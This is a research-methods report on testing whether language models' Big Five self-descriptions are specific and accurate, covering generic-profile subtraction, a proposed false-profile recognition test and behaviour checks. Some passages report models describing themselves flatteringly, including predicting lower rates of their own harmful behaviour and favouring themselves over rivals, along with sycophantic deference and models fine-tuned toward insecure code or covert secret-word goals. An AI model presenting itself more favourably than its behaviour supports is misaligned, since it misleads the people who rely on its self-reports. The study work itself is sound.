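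This approach lets a language model's ratings still show a high or low overall level, which matched pairs largely hide. But someone can love to help without needing to, so a lower score on the new item may reflect its different meaning. Bäckström and Björklund tested only people, and a model that recognises the trait behind a neutral item might still choose the answer that suits a good assistant.

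### Whether the correction removes a real trait

Some psychologists object that correcting for desirability removes part of what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Agreeableness is desirable, so an agreeable person who answers accurately will give desirable answers. A correction that treats all such answers as flattery will underestimate how agreeable that person is.

McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, tested this with 215 adults and their spouses. The adults rated their own personalities and filled in two "lie scales", which contain statements that are desirable but rarely true, or undesirable but common, so claiming too many rare virtues looks suspicious. As Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) explain the test, if lie scales measured only a person's style of answering, correcting self-ratings for lie-scale scores should bring them closer to other people's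 ratings.

In most cases, correcting self-ratings for lie-scale scores made them agree less with spouse ratings. For neuroticism, the correlation fell from .58 to .49. McCrae and Costa concluded that the lie scales mostly measured real personality, and that researchers should question the widespread practice of correcting for them.

Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues (2019), in *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings*, reply that spouses are biased too. They had both members of 70 couples fill in a lie scale. Spouses who scored higher on it rated their partners as less neurotic (−.27), more agreeable (.24) and more conscientious (.33). If both partners give overly favorable ratings, their ratings will agree partly because of this shared bias, and removing it will reduce the agreement even though the correction is right. The researchers also note that McCrae and Costa's participants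 were anonymous volunteers with little reason to distort their answers, unlike job applicants.

The reply weakens McCrae and Costa's evidence but doesn't show that corrections work. The sample was small, and Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues could not test their explanation of the fall in agreement. They argue that a spouse's lie score can't reflect the partner's real personality, but it could if agreeable people tend to live with agreeable partners.

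Lie scales are even harder to interpret for a language model. They list virtues that are rare in people, such as always being willing to admit a mistake. An assistant may have some of these virtues, because developers can train it never to swear or lose its temper. A high lie score would then come from accurate answers, and correcting for it would remove a real difference between the assistant and people.

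The dispute between the psychologists also matters for checking a model's self-description. A second language model asked to judge the first one's personality may share its preference for flattering descriptions, as a spouse might, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the description is true. A better criterion is how often the model admits errors it has made, because that count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's character.

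## Subtracting the profile that fits any assistant

A language model's self-description can survive rewording and be free of direction bias and flattery, yet still fit every assistant. Forer's students mistook a generic description for a personal one because they didn't know how their classmates would answer. A researcher can find out how other language models answer by giving them the same questionnaire. The average of their answers is the generic profile, and subtracting it from one model's answers leaves that model's distinctive profile.

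### Accuracy that comes from knowing the typical person

The method comes from research on how well people judge one another. In a common experiment of the 1950s, a judge filled in a questionnaire the way they thought another person would. If the guesses matched that person's own answers, the judge got a high score for "empathy" or "diagnostic competence". Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that he turned into a well-known article in 1955, objected that such scores mix several abilities. A judge who knows that most people call themselves considerate will guess right about most people without learning anything about them individually.

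Cronbach measured a judge's error by summing the squared differences between predicted and actual answers, and showed algebraically that this sum splits into four parts. Each has a counterpart in language models' answers.

| Component | What the judge has to know | Counterpart in models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | how high people answer on the whole | how high the whole group of models answers |
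| Differential elevation | who answers higher than others across all items | one model's direction bias |
| Stereotype accuracy | which items most people agree with | the generic profile |
| Differential accuracy | on which items this person departs from the rest | the distinctive profile |

A judge who predicts the group's average answers for everybody makes no error on elevation or stereotype accuracy, and errs only where individuals differ from the average. This strategy can be hard to beat. Cronbach cites evidence that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described the typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the stranger as an individual.

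Cronbach illustrated the analysis with data from Cornell University, where eight candidates for a job as interviewers had interviewed one another. After each interview, both people answered questions such as how much at ease they had felt, and predicted the other's answers. Their predictions of how the average answer varied from item to item had an average correlation of .71 with the truth. Their predictions of who would answer higher or lower than others were generally only slightly better than chance. Cronbach himself said that eight people are too few to generalise from, but these candidates seem to have known much more about interviewees in general than about the particular person they had just met.

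Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015) write in *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* that Cronbach's critique nearly ended this line of research for several decades. They think psychologists overreacted, since his work also contained the techniques for separating the components.

### Splitting a profile in two

*A Framework for Profile Similarity* (Furr, 2008) addresses the same problem in comparisons of whole personality profiles. Most people's profiles somewhat resemble the average profile, so any two people's profiles tend to resemble each other, even if the two people have nothing distinctive in common. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* warns that profiles are easy to misinterpret unless researchers separate the sample averages from the individual's deviations. Psychologists usually call these averages the "normative" profile, which this report calls the generic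 profile.

The formula is a subtraction:

d = x − g

Here x is a respondent's answer to an item, g is the comparison group's average answer to that item, and d is the distinctive part of the respondent's answer. The researcher calculates d for every item or trait.

The subtraction makes a large difference when the subjects are people. *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others* compares people's self-descriptions with descriptions by their mothers and friends.

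| Pair of descriptions | Correlation before subtraction | Correlation after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Self and mother | .47 | .29 |
| Self and friend | .41 | .23 |
| Mother and friend | .45 | .20 |

Mothers and friends knew something specific about these people, but much of the apparent agreement came from everyone describing a fairly typical person.

Subtraction also removes much of the flattery that respondents share. *What Is Beautiful Is Good and More Accurately Understood* notes that the average person's profile is highly desirable, so seeing someone as typical usually means seeing them favourably. If a model describes itself more favourably than other models describe themselves, some of that flattery will remain in its distinctive profile.

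### A worked example

Suppose two assistants and a comparison group get these invented scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Neuroticism is reverse-scored and listed as emotional stability, so a high score is desirable for every trait.

| Trait | Generic profile | Model A | Model B | A minus generic | B minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
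| Extraversion | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Agreeableness | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Emotional stability | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

To correlate the two models' scores, subtract each model's own average (4.34 for A, 4.30 for B) from its five scores. Multiplying the results trait by trait and adding them up gives 0.390, and the sums of squares are 0.752 for A and 0.300 for B. The correlation is therefore

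0.390/√(0.752 × 0.300) = .82

The same calculation on the last two columns gives

0.014/√(0.008 × 0.292) = .29

The models look very similar before the subtraction and only weakly similar after it. Of the 0.390 in the first calculation, only 0.014 comes from a match between the two distinctive profiles. The other 0.376 depends on the generic profile, which both models largely share.

It also helps to report how closely each model matches the generic profile. Model A correlates with it at above .99, so its profile is almost exactly that of the typical assistant. Model B correlates at .84, and it scores noticeably higher on extraversion and lower on conscientiousness than is typical.

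The correlation of .29 means very little because it is based on only five points, which gives it a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.80 to +.93. Lowering model A's openness from 4.4 to 4.3 would change the correlation to −.03, and the wording of the prompt can easily cause a difference of 0.1.

Item-level profiles give much narrower intervals. If the correlation of .29 came from the 44 items of the BFI-44, the interval would run from about −.01 to +.54. With the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO, it would run from about +.18 to +.39. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, because items that measure the same trait partly repeat one another. Allik and colleagues worked at a level between broad traits and single items, comparing people on 30 narrower traits, or facets, each measured by eight items.

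A correlation also doesn't measure how large the departures are. Model A's scores differ from the generic profile by 0.08 points on average and model B's by 0.20. If A's scores change by 0.3 points between wordings, as many models' answers do, model A has no distinctive profile worth interpreting, whatever the correlation. A report should therefore give the size of the departures next to the spread from the stability checks.

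### Mistakes that create or hide a distinctive profile

Subtracting the generic profile removes only the group's average direction bias, so each model keeps any bias beyond that average. Suppose two models have exactly average traits, but both lean 0.5 points further towards "agree" than the group average. On the original answers, both distinctive profiles are +0.5 on every item, which is easy to recognise as a bias and doesn't affect a correlation. After reverse-scoring, both are +0.5 on forward-keyed items and −0.5 on reverse-keyed ones. The two profiles now correlate perfectly, but only because both models have the same bias towards "agree".

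The researcher should therefore compare items before reverse-scoring them, or remove the bias first. Otherwise the result may be mostly bias, which made up 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models in Meyer and colleagues' study.

The comparison average should leave out the model under test. Including it in a group of N models multiplies each of its departures from the average by (N − 1)/N. This hardly matters with 50 models, but with four it makes the distinctive profile 25 percent too small.

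Some researchers, including Allik and colleagues, also divide each departure by the standard deviation of the group's answers. A departure of 0.2 then becomes 2 on an item with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.4 on an item with a standard deviation of 0.5. This highlights unusual answers on items where the models nearly agree, but it also magnifies noise on those items. The division is impossible when every model gives the same answer, because the standard deviation is zero.

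The top of the scale can also hide differences between models. If the generic answer to "I am considerate" is 4.7 out of 5, a model can score at most 0.3 above it but as much as 3.7 below. Two models that differ in how considerate they are may both answer 5. Items that even a considerate respondent might not fully endorse would leave more room to tell them apart.

### Estimating both parts together

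Correlating two distinctive profiles measures agreement for only one pair. In 2010 the psychologist Jeremy Biesanz published a more general method, the social accuracy model, which estimates the generic and distinctive parts of agreement for many people in one analysis. *Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of online dating, uses it to measure how well people's impressions match the self-descriptions of the people they judge. The researchers subtract the sample average from each self-description to get its distinctive profile, then use the distinctive and generic profiles together to predict the impressions.

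The same method can test whether a model's distinctive profile is repeatable. The researcher gives the questionnaire in two wordings and predicts the answers to the second from the first:

answer in second wording = c + β₁ × generic profile + β₂ × distinctive profile in first wording + error

The constant c captures the general level of the answers. A β₁ near 1 means the model follows the generic profile closely. A β₂ near 1 means its departures from that profile recur at full size when the wording changes, while a β₂ near 0 means they were specific to the first wording. Analysing all the models together gives an average for each coefficient and shows how far individual models differ from it.

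A plain correlation between a model's answers to the two wordings wouldn't show whether its departures from the generic profile are stable. The two sets of answers could correlate at .9 because both follow that profile, even if the departures that supposedly distinguish the model change completely.

This also suggests how much weight to give an unusual score. Cronbach showed that a judge with imperfect information should predict smaller differences between people than exist, and should treat people as nearly alike when the information is poor. One of the Cornell judges ranked the items by their average answers very well, with a correlation of .92, but scored poorly on stereotype accuracy. The judge had expected the averages to vary much more than they did (a standard deviation of .76 against an actual .44).

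The same caution applies to a model's scores. Suppose the generic score for agreeableness is 4.7, a model scores 4.3, and β₂ is 0.25. If the model otherwise follows the generic profile, the best guess for its score in a new wording is 4.7 + 0.25 × (4.3 − 4.7) = 4.6. The 4.3 alone is therefore weak evidence that this model is the least agreeable assistant in the group.

### Choosing the comparison group

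Each comparison group answers a different question. Here is an invented assistant that scores 4.6 for agreeableness.

| Comparison | Average score | Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.7 | +0.9 | Does the assistant describe itself as more agreeable than people do? |
| Other assistants | 4.7 | −0.1 | Does it stand out among assistants? |
| Its own base model | 3.3 | +1.3 | How did post-training change the answers? |
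| Its rating of a typical assistant | 4.5 | +0.1 | Does it describe itself differently from assistants in general? |
| Its rating of a named rival | 4.2 | +0.4 | Does it describe itself more favourably than the rival? |

Comparisons with people produce the most striking results. In November 2026, Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reported that seven models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, had described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. This result is informative about assistants as a group, but it can't help anyone choose between them. It is also doubtful whether a questionnaire item means the same thing for a program as for a person.

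A researcher has to compare a model with other assistants to learn whether it stands out. *Vibe Check* (2025) reports these average openness scores for three assistants over 30 runs each, and classes all three as high. The last column compares each assistant with the average of the other two.

| Assistant | Openness | Difference from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.86 | +0.51 |
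| ChatGPT-4o | 4.68 | +0.24 |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | 4.03 | −0.74 |

All three models are labeled "high" in openness, but the self-reported score of DeepSeek's model was considerably lower than the other two. Its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.18 between runs, so chance variation can't explain the gap, but differences in how the models respond to this particular wording might.

Three assistants are too few for a good comparison group, and a larger group can also be poor if many of its models are closely related. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods. If 20 of 30 models come from one developer, the average mostly reflects that developer's models, and every other model will look distinctive. Averaging scores within each model family first and then across families prevents this.

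Contreras derived five scales from models' answers to items about their own behaviour, then repeated the analysis with each developer's models left out in turn. Most of the scales barely changed, but the verbosity scale depended heavily on OpenAI's four models. Without them, its similarity to the original version was only .611, on an index where .95 or more counts as equivalent.

Models of different sizes and ages may also need separate averages. Allik and colleagues calculated separate averages for men and women, and in their two largest samples also for people above and below 30, so that a young man's distinctive profile wouldn't just consist of what young men have in common. Similarly, a leading model from late 2026 would be compared with other leading models from about the same time. Compared with small open models from 2024, it would look distinctive in ways that all its competitors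 share.

A researcher can also compare an assistant with its base model, which has had only pretraining. The two share that pretraining, so most of the difference in their answers should come from post-training. *The Personality Illusion* makes a more detailed comparison by following trait profiles through successive stages of training. This can show where in training the usual profile arises, but an assistant that differs greatly from its base model isn't necessarily distinctive, since its competitors may have changed in the same way.

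The researcher can also ask the model to fill in the questionnaire for "a typical AI assistant". Cronbach defined a similar measure for people, assumed self-typicality, which compares a judge's self-description with the judge's picture of the average other person. If the model's two sets of answers are the same, its self-description probably draws on a general idea of assistants rather than on anything specific to that model.

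However, the test measures what the model has learned about assistants, which may be out of date if the model's training data contains a lot of text about older systems. A model might rate itself as more careful than the typical assistant because it has learned that assistants invent facts, which could be true of the older ones.

A model asked about a named rival may know the rival's reputation better than its behaviour. It could also rate the rival lower because it prefers its own developer's products. The researcher can check for this preference by having each model rate both itself and the other. If each describes itself as more agreeable than the other by 0.4 points, at least one of them is wrong, and the ratings reflect self-preference more than agreeableness.

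### How little distinguishes 244 models

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested how far Big Five scores tell models apart. They first checked whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires suit language models. The original items, written for people, did not describe models well enough, but items adapted for models could. They then gave the best of the five questionnaires to 244 models from 49 families, more than four times as many models as Meyer and colleagues tested.

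Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores. If the overall standard deviation were 1 point, the standard deviation between models would be √0.03 = 0.17 points. Someone who had never tested a particular model could then guess the average score across all models and usually be within 0.2 points of that model's own average.

Four of the five trait scores also merged into one, with correlations of .92 or more. The traits are much more distinct in people, with an average correlation of .27 in Bäckström and Björklund's data. At .92, two scores share about 85 percent of their variance, so any one of the four scores gives almost as much information as all of them. A five-trait profile of a model may therefore contain only about two separate pieces of information.

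Several things could make traits merge like this. Cronbach mentions the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone as good or bad affects every specific rating. A model that has learned a general picture of a good assistant might answer in the same way. If some models have learned that picture more fully than others, scores on all the desirable traits will rise and fall together across models. A direction bias can have the same effect wherever most of a scale's items are keyed in one direction.

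Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, which have gone through post-training. Their results suggest that this training systematically shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. This supports Contreras's "helpful assistant" explanation and suggests that the generic profile comes more from how developers train assistants than from the text that models learn from.

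But the shift could come from a change in behaviour, a change in self-description or both. Base models are also harder to test, because they continue a text instead of following an instruction. If their answers are partly random, their averages will lie near the middle of the scale, and some of the shift may come from instruction-tuned models answering more consistently.

Other studies seem to find larger differences between models. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* reports significant differences, which are compatible with the 3 percent figure because even a tiny difference is statistically significant with enough repeated runs. But the gap of 0.83 points in openness between Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat V3 is not tiny. Some pairs of models can differ a great deal even when the average across 244 models is low.

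The Big Five may also be the wrong place to look for differences. Contreras's items cover traits on which assistants might plausibly differ, such as how readily they refuse a request. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average of the 25 models, and the models' scores were very stable across repeated runs (correlations of at least .965).

But those differences depended heavily on the question format. Contreras also wrote scenario items, which describe a situation and offer four possible responses. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the rating items for the same behaviours, with an average correlation of −.07. A model's distinctive profile can therefore be highly repeatable in one format and disappear in another, so a claim that a model stands out needs evidence from at least two formats.

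Models also resemble one another when they answer on behalf of people. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that employees simulated by its 37 models gave answers that varied too little and were much alike across models. The best model scored 0.81 for its overall match with real employees' answers. A statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers, with no language model involved, scored 0.82, so a good overall match required no special insight into individuals, as with Cronbach's judges.

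On current evidence, most of an assistant's Big Five profile is generic. This makes the profile nearly useless for choosing between assistants, but it can still be accurate. If all 244 models were patient with confused customers, subtracting the generic profile would remove that patience from the results, along with every other trait they share.

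## Testing whether a model accepts a false profile as its own

The controls so far all use a model's answers to questionnaire items, whereas Forer gave his students a finished description and asked whether it fit. A model would show the Barnum effect in the strict sense if it accepted another model's profile, or one that fits any assistant, as readily as its own.

### How well people recognise their own profiles

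In a 1955 study, Sundberg asked people to choose between a fake personality report and the real one based on their answers to the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire. Dickson and Kelly note that only the women tended to prefer the fake report.

In later experiments, people often did better. In 1979, Greene and two colleagues gave students their real profile from another questionnaire and a reversed one that described the opposite of their scores. Senior and graduate students could reliably pick the real profile. Second-year students failed in a first experiment but succeeded in a second. The first experiment had only 17 students, and 13 of them (76 percent) would have had to choose correctly to beat guessing at the 5 percent level, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

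A reversed profile is easy to reject. In *Science versus the stars*, Wyman and Vyse (2008) gave 52 students the harder task of telling their own Big Five profile from a bogus one. Vyse reports in *Why Are Millennials Turning to Astrology?* (Pocketmags) that the bogus profile was another person's and that 79 percent of the students, about 41, chose correctly, when 33 correct choices would have been enough to beat guessing. The students could not pick out their own astrological reading, although they rated both kinds of description as accurate.

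In a 1985 test of astrology, participants failed to pick their own questionnaire profile out of three. Vague wording may account for some of the failures, since Dickson and Kelly say that people can often easily tell true feedback from false when the feedback is specific.

Ratings are a less sensitive measure than choices. Poškus gave 64 students the opposite of their real Big Five profile, and their median accuracy rating was 5 out of 7, above the middle of the scale. The median was 6 for real profiles, flattering profiles and profiles that described every trait as average. Students judged single statements more carefully. Among those who got the flattering profile, ratings of the extraversion and conscientiousness statements correlated with measured scores on those traits at .53 and .57, respectively. Poškus recommends collecting ratings of both the whole profile and its individual statements.

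People may also recognise a profile because they remember their answers. Discover's *Are personality tests any more accurate than astrology?* points out that Wyman and Vyse's students still made mistakes, although they had filled in the questionnaire only weeks earlier. *Måling av personlighet* (2005) describes a 2002 Norwegian experiment in which Andersen and Nordvik avoided this problem by asking participants how far they agreed with an arbitrary Big Five profile before giving them the questionnaire. The closer the profile was to their later scores, the more they had agreed with it. However, reading the profile may have influenced their answers, as the astrological profiles did in the 1974 experiment.

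### A protocol for a language model

No one appears to have published an experiment in which a language model rates false profiles as its own, so this protocol is a proposal.

1. Give the questionnaire to the model under test and to a few dozen other assistants, and remove direction bias from the scores.
2. Turn the scores into text with a fixed template of one sentence per trait, so that the profiles differ only in content.
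3. Show the model one profile at a time, each in a new conversation, as "your results". Ask it to rate the accuracy of the whole profile from 1 to 5, and then of each sentence.
4. Repeat this with the same texts presented as "another assistant's results".
5. In a separate task, show the model its own profile and those of three other assistants, with random order and random letters as labels, and ask which is its own.
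6. Have the other assistants do both tasks with the same profiles.

The rating task uses five profiles:

| Profile | How to make it | What a high rating would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Own | The model's measured scores | The model describes itself consistently. |
| Another model's | The measured scores of a different assistant | The model accepts a profile that belongs to someone else. |
| Generic | The average scores of the other assistants | The model accepts what fits any assistant. |
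| Reversed | 6 minus each of the model's scores | The model accepts almost anything. |
| Barnum sketch | Vague statements that nearly all assistants accept | Vague wording is enough to win acceptance. |

If the template calls every score above 4 "high", most assistants will get the same text, and a model will have nothing to recognise as its own. The template could instead compare each score with those of other assistants, as in "more outgoing than most assistants".

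Subtracting each score from 6 turns a typical assistant's profile into that of a rude, careless and anxious one. Any assistant might reject that profile just because assistants are supposed to be polite. A more demanding test reverses only the departures from the generic profile. If a model scores 3.9 for extraversion and the generic score is 3.5, the full reversal gives 6 − 3.9 = 2.1, but the milder one gives 3.5 − 0.4 = 3.1. The milder version is as close to the generic profile as the real one is, so the model can't reject it just for being unusual.

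### Reading the ratings

Suppose the model gives its own profile an average rating of 4.3, another model's 4.2 and the reversed profile 1.9. The gap of 2.4 between its own profile and the reversed one means that its ratings depend on the content and that it doesn't accept every description of itself. The gap relevant to the Barnum effect is the 0.1 between its own profile and the other model's. The model accepts the other model's profile almost as readily as its own, so its agreement with a profile is almost no evidence of whose profile it is.

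A few trials would be enough to detect the larger gap. If the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5 from trial to trial, an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap as small as 0.1 requires (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5²/0.1² = 196 pairs of ratings.

The 0.1 may not reflect recognition at all, because one profile may simply be more attractive. The other model's ratings can reveal this:

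| | Model A's profile | Model B's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by model A | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Rating by model B | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Model A rates its own profile 0.1 higher than model B's, but model B rates model A's profile 0.2 higher than its own. On average, the models rate their own profiles 4.25 and each other's 4.30, so there is no sign that either recognises its own.

In the choice task, a model that guesses will be right 25 percent of the time. To beat guessing at the 5 percent level, it needs these results:

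| Number of choices | Correct choices needed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 40 | 16 | 40% |
| 100 | 33 | 33% |

A model whose true rate of picking its own profile is 40 percent would need about 70 choices to have an 80 percent chance of passing. Those choices should use different wordings, as in the stability checks, and also different sets of competing profiles.

Popular profiles can distort the results of this task too. Suppose four models choose among their own four profiles, and all four pick model A's 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. The average success rate is (70 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = 25 percent, which is chance, even though model A seems to recognise itself well. The average over all the models whose profiles are on offer is therefore a safer measure than one model's success rate.

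### Other reasons for accepting or rejecting a profile

Assistants tend to defer to users, a tendency known as sycophancy, and the words "your results" invite agreement. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which studied people who received fictitious predictions from an AI, likens the Barnum effect to sycophancy in models. Step 4 of the protocol measures sycophancy. If every profile is rated 0.6 points higher as "your results" than as "another assistant's results", the label is responsible. A uniform rise doesn't change the gap between two profiles' ratings, unless the ratings are too close to 5 to rise that much. Telling the model that some of the profiles are false also helps.

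Forer's original sketch is a poor choice for the Barnum condition because it is probably in the models' training data. Mind Hacks' *You are kind strong willed but can be self critical* (2009), for instance, reprints much of it next to an explanation of the effect. A model that recognises the sketch may reject it as a known trick but accept an unfamiliar one that is just as vague. The researcher could instead write a new sketch, with sentences such as "You usually answer directly, but you sometimes add more detail than the user needs," and check that nearly all assistants accept them before using it in the test.

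The profiles should also come from a template, because if a model writes its own profile, a correct choice may show only that it recognised its own style. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can tell their own text from that of people and other models, even from a sentence or two. However, other researchers tested ten models in 2025 and found that they rarely did better than chance.

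A more basic problem is that a model, like Forer's students, may not know how the others answered. Its training data may contain very little about competitors released at about the same time, so it could fail to pick its own profile because it knows too little about theirs. Showing the generic profile alongside the four options would give it some of the missing information.

Passing the test would show that the model's self-description is specific and repeatable, but the description could still be false. The profile summarises the model's own questionnaire answers, so the model could pass by predicting how it would answer the items again and looking for the closest match.

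### The closest evidence from ordinary models

Big Five profiles may differ too little between assistants for any assistant to recognise its own. One-word answers differ much more. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". A model that answers "petrichor" where most others answer "lavender" tends to do so again. A simple program compared the answers with stored counts of how often each model gives each answer. From 40 answers, it identified the exact model 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for guessing.

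An easier version of the choice task could use lists of such answers instead of personality profiles. Success would not be evidence about traits, but failure would be surprising, since an outside program does so well with the same material.

Parikh found that adding a system prompt reduced the program's accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, so the researcher should use the same system prompt when measuring the profile and when testing recognition. The researcher should also use the same company to run the model both times. Parikh checked 96 services offering 13 open models and found four that did not match the model they claimed to offer, including one that was selling Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick.

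In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) came closest to the proposed protocol. They gave six models records of measured behaviour, such as how often a model abandoned correct answers in various academic subjects when a user disagreed. Each model read its own record and those of the other five, then predicted the rates in situations that each record left out. The predictions correlated with the true rates at .24 when a model read its own record and at .25 when it read another's. Telling the models whose record they were reading made almost no difference.

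A model with some private knowledge of its own tendencies should have predicted better from its own record. But the models were asked only to predict, not to say whether a record described them, so the result doesn't directly measure whether a model accepts a false profile.

Blandfort and Pawar also asked the six models, without showing them a record, to predict how accurate each model would be in different subjects. On average, the models predicted their own results about as well as one another's (.16 against .15). Llama 3.3 70B's predictions of its own results correlated with its actual results at only .07, compared with .29 to .50 for the other five models' predictions of Llama's results. When shown the exact test questions, models also did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about capable AI agents in general (.24 against .28). They did give more flattering answers about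 themselves, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 9 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

### Models trained to have a known tendency

Models can sometimes describe themselves specifically and accurately. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give a model an unusual tendency and then ask about it. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a narrow set of examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. The models could afterwards describe the behaviour.

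Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, followed this up with Gemma and Qwen models in the same three settings. In one, the model plays a game where it must get the user to say a secret word without saying the word first.

| Trained tendency | Example of a question | Answers that described the tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
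| Writing insecure code | Is the code you write secure or insecure? | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | The same, with "spring" in the list | 56% |

Answers in which a model describes its code as insecure are very unlike Barnum statements. Hardly any assistant would describe its code this way, so the generic profile cannot explain the answers. Desirability bias cannot explain them either, because they are unflattering.

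However, training on thousands of risky choices may have made the model more likely to say "risk" whoever the question is about, rather than giving it self-knowledge. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced the self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity, which would fit this explanation. A useful control would be to ask the same model whether another assistant prefers risk or safety. If it answers "risk" again, its first answer was not specifically about itself.

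The ability also seems narrow. The internal patterns for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated. When the researchers applied the pattern from one setting to the questions from the other, only 10 to 22 percent of the answers described the relevant tendency. This suggests the models had learned separate facts about themselves instead of a general skill at describing themselves.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. Each model predicted its own answers better than a different model trained on the same data did, and its predictions changed when the researchers altered its behaviour. The researchers concluded that models have some privileged access to information about themselves.

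Blandfort and Pawar's later test supports a weaker claim. They fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own direction bias, measured as how much more often the model claimed a behaviour when this meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". On topics left out of the training, the correlation between predicted and actual bias rose from .76 to about .95 for a Gemma model and from −.17 to about .7 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But the training also changed the bias, so the models' predictions partly described their bias before training. The improvement did not generally extend to other behaviours.

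They also trained a Llama model with Binder's method and tested it on decisions about people from different demographic groups. Its self-reports matched its behaviour better than before, but so did the average behaviour of other models. The whole gain came from the model becoming more typical.

A fine-tuned model would be a good test of the false-profile protocol. The researcher could train an assistant to prefer risky gambles, write a profile saying it takes risks that most assistants avoid, and mix this profile with those of three ordinary assistants. If the fine-tuned model can't pick out even its own profile, the task is too hard or the prompt is unclear, and an ordinary assistant's failure at the same task means little.

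## Comparing self-description with behaviour

The controls so far compare a model's answers with other answers, so they can't distinguish an assistant that is kind from one that has only learned to call itself kind. The two differ only in how they treat people, so the researcher has to look at their behaviour.

In the invented example for the stability check, "learned self-description" and "real disposition" were equally likely after a stable score. Suppose the researcher now tests the model in 100 awkward conversations, having decided beforehand that it passes if people rate at least 80 of its replies as considerate.

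| Explanation of the high score | Chance before the test | Chance of passing if it is true | Chance after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident of the prompt | 5% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| Learned self-description | 47.5% | 20% | 18% | 81% |
| Real disposition | 47.5% | 90% | 80% | 10% |

The test is informative because a model without the disposition would usually fail it. If the conversations were so easy that such a model passed 85 percent of the time, a pass would raise the chance that a model has the disposition only from 47.5 to 49 percent.

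### Testing the level and testing the ranking

The main published comparisons use correlations. A correlation across models can show whether models with higher trait scores also display more of the matching behaviour, but not whether a self-description that all the models share is true.

The correlation between assistants' self-ratings and their behaviour does not measure how careful they are. Suppose ten assistants rate their own conscientiousness between 4.4 and 4.6, and each catches 88 to 92 percent of the errors that a researcher has planted in its work. If the small differences in self-rating are unrelated to the small differences in error-catching, the correlation is zero. Ten other assistants could catch only 8 to 12 percent of the errors and still show a correlation of .9.

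A near-zero correlation between personality scores and behaviour is strong evidence against using the scores to choose between assistants, but much weaker evidence against the claim that assistants in general are agreeable. To test that claim, the researcher has to compare how agreeably the assistants behave with a standard, such as a pass mark set in advance or the results of people who did the same tasks.

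### How to run the comparison

Contreras ran one of the most complete comparisons, which illustrates most of these steps:

1. Choose behaviours that the trait should predict before looking at the scores. For agreeableness, this could be how the model answers an insulting user, and for empathy, how it replies to someone in distress. The prompts should leave room for the opposite behaviour. Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that invited a behaviour without requiring it.
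2. Collect the replies in new conversations that contain no questionnaire items, so that the model can't match its behaviour to its earlier answers. Contreras collected five replies to each request from each of the 25 models, or 2,500 in total.
3. Have people rate the replies without telling them which model wrote which. Contreras paid 151 people, who first practised on two examples, for 906 ratings of 300 replies. Each rating covered five statements about the reply. Contreras randomly worded each statement in a forward or reverse direction, as a guard against the raters' own direction bias.
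4. Estimate how reliable the ratings are and correct the correlation for it.
5. Where possible, count the behaviour as well, and check that the count agrees with people's ratings. Contreras's counts of words and disclaimers rose with people's ratings of verbosity. But models that used more refusal phrases got lower ratings for caution (−.42), so Contreras did not interpret that count.

*Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) notes that observers judge other people's extraversion and conscientiousness most accurately, and have more trouble with agreeableness and emotional stability, especially when they don't know the person well. If the same holds for language models, measuring agreeableness and emotional stability, which are central to the usual assistant profile, requires more raters.

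To estimate reliability, the researcher randomly splits each model's ratings into two halves, averages each half and correlates the two sets of averages across models. Half the ratings are less reliable than all of them, so a standard formula adjusts the result upwards:

reliability = 2r/(1 + r)

If the halves correlate at .45, the reliability of the full set is 0.90/1.45 = .62, the figure Contreras reports for ratings of how guarded the models were.

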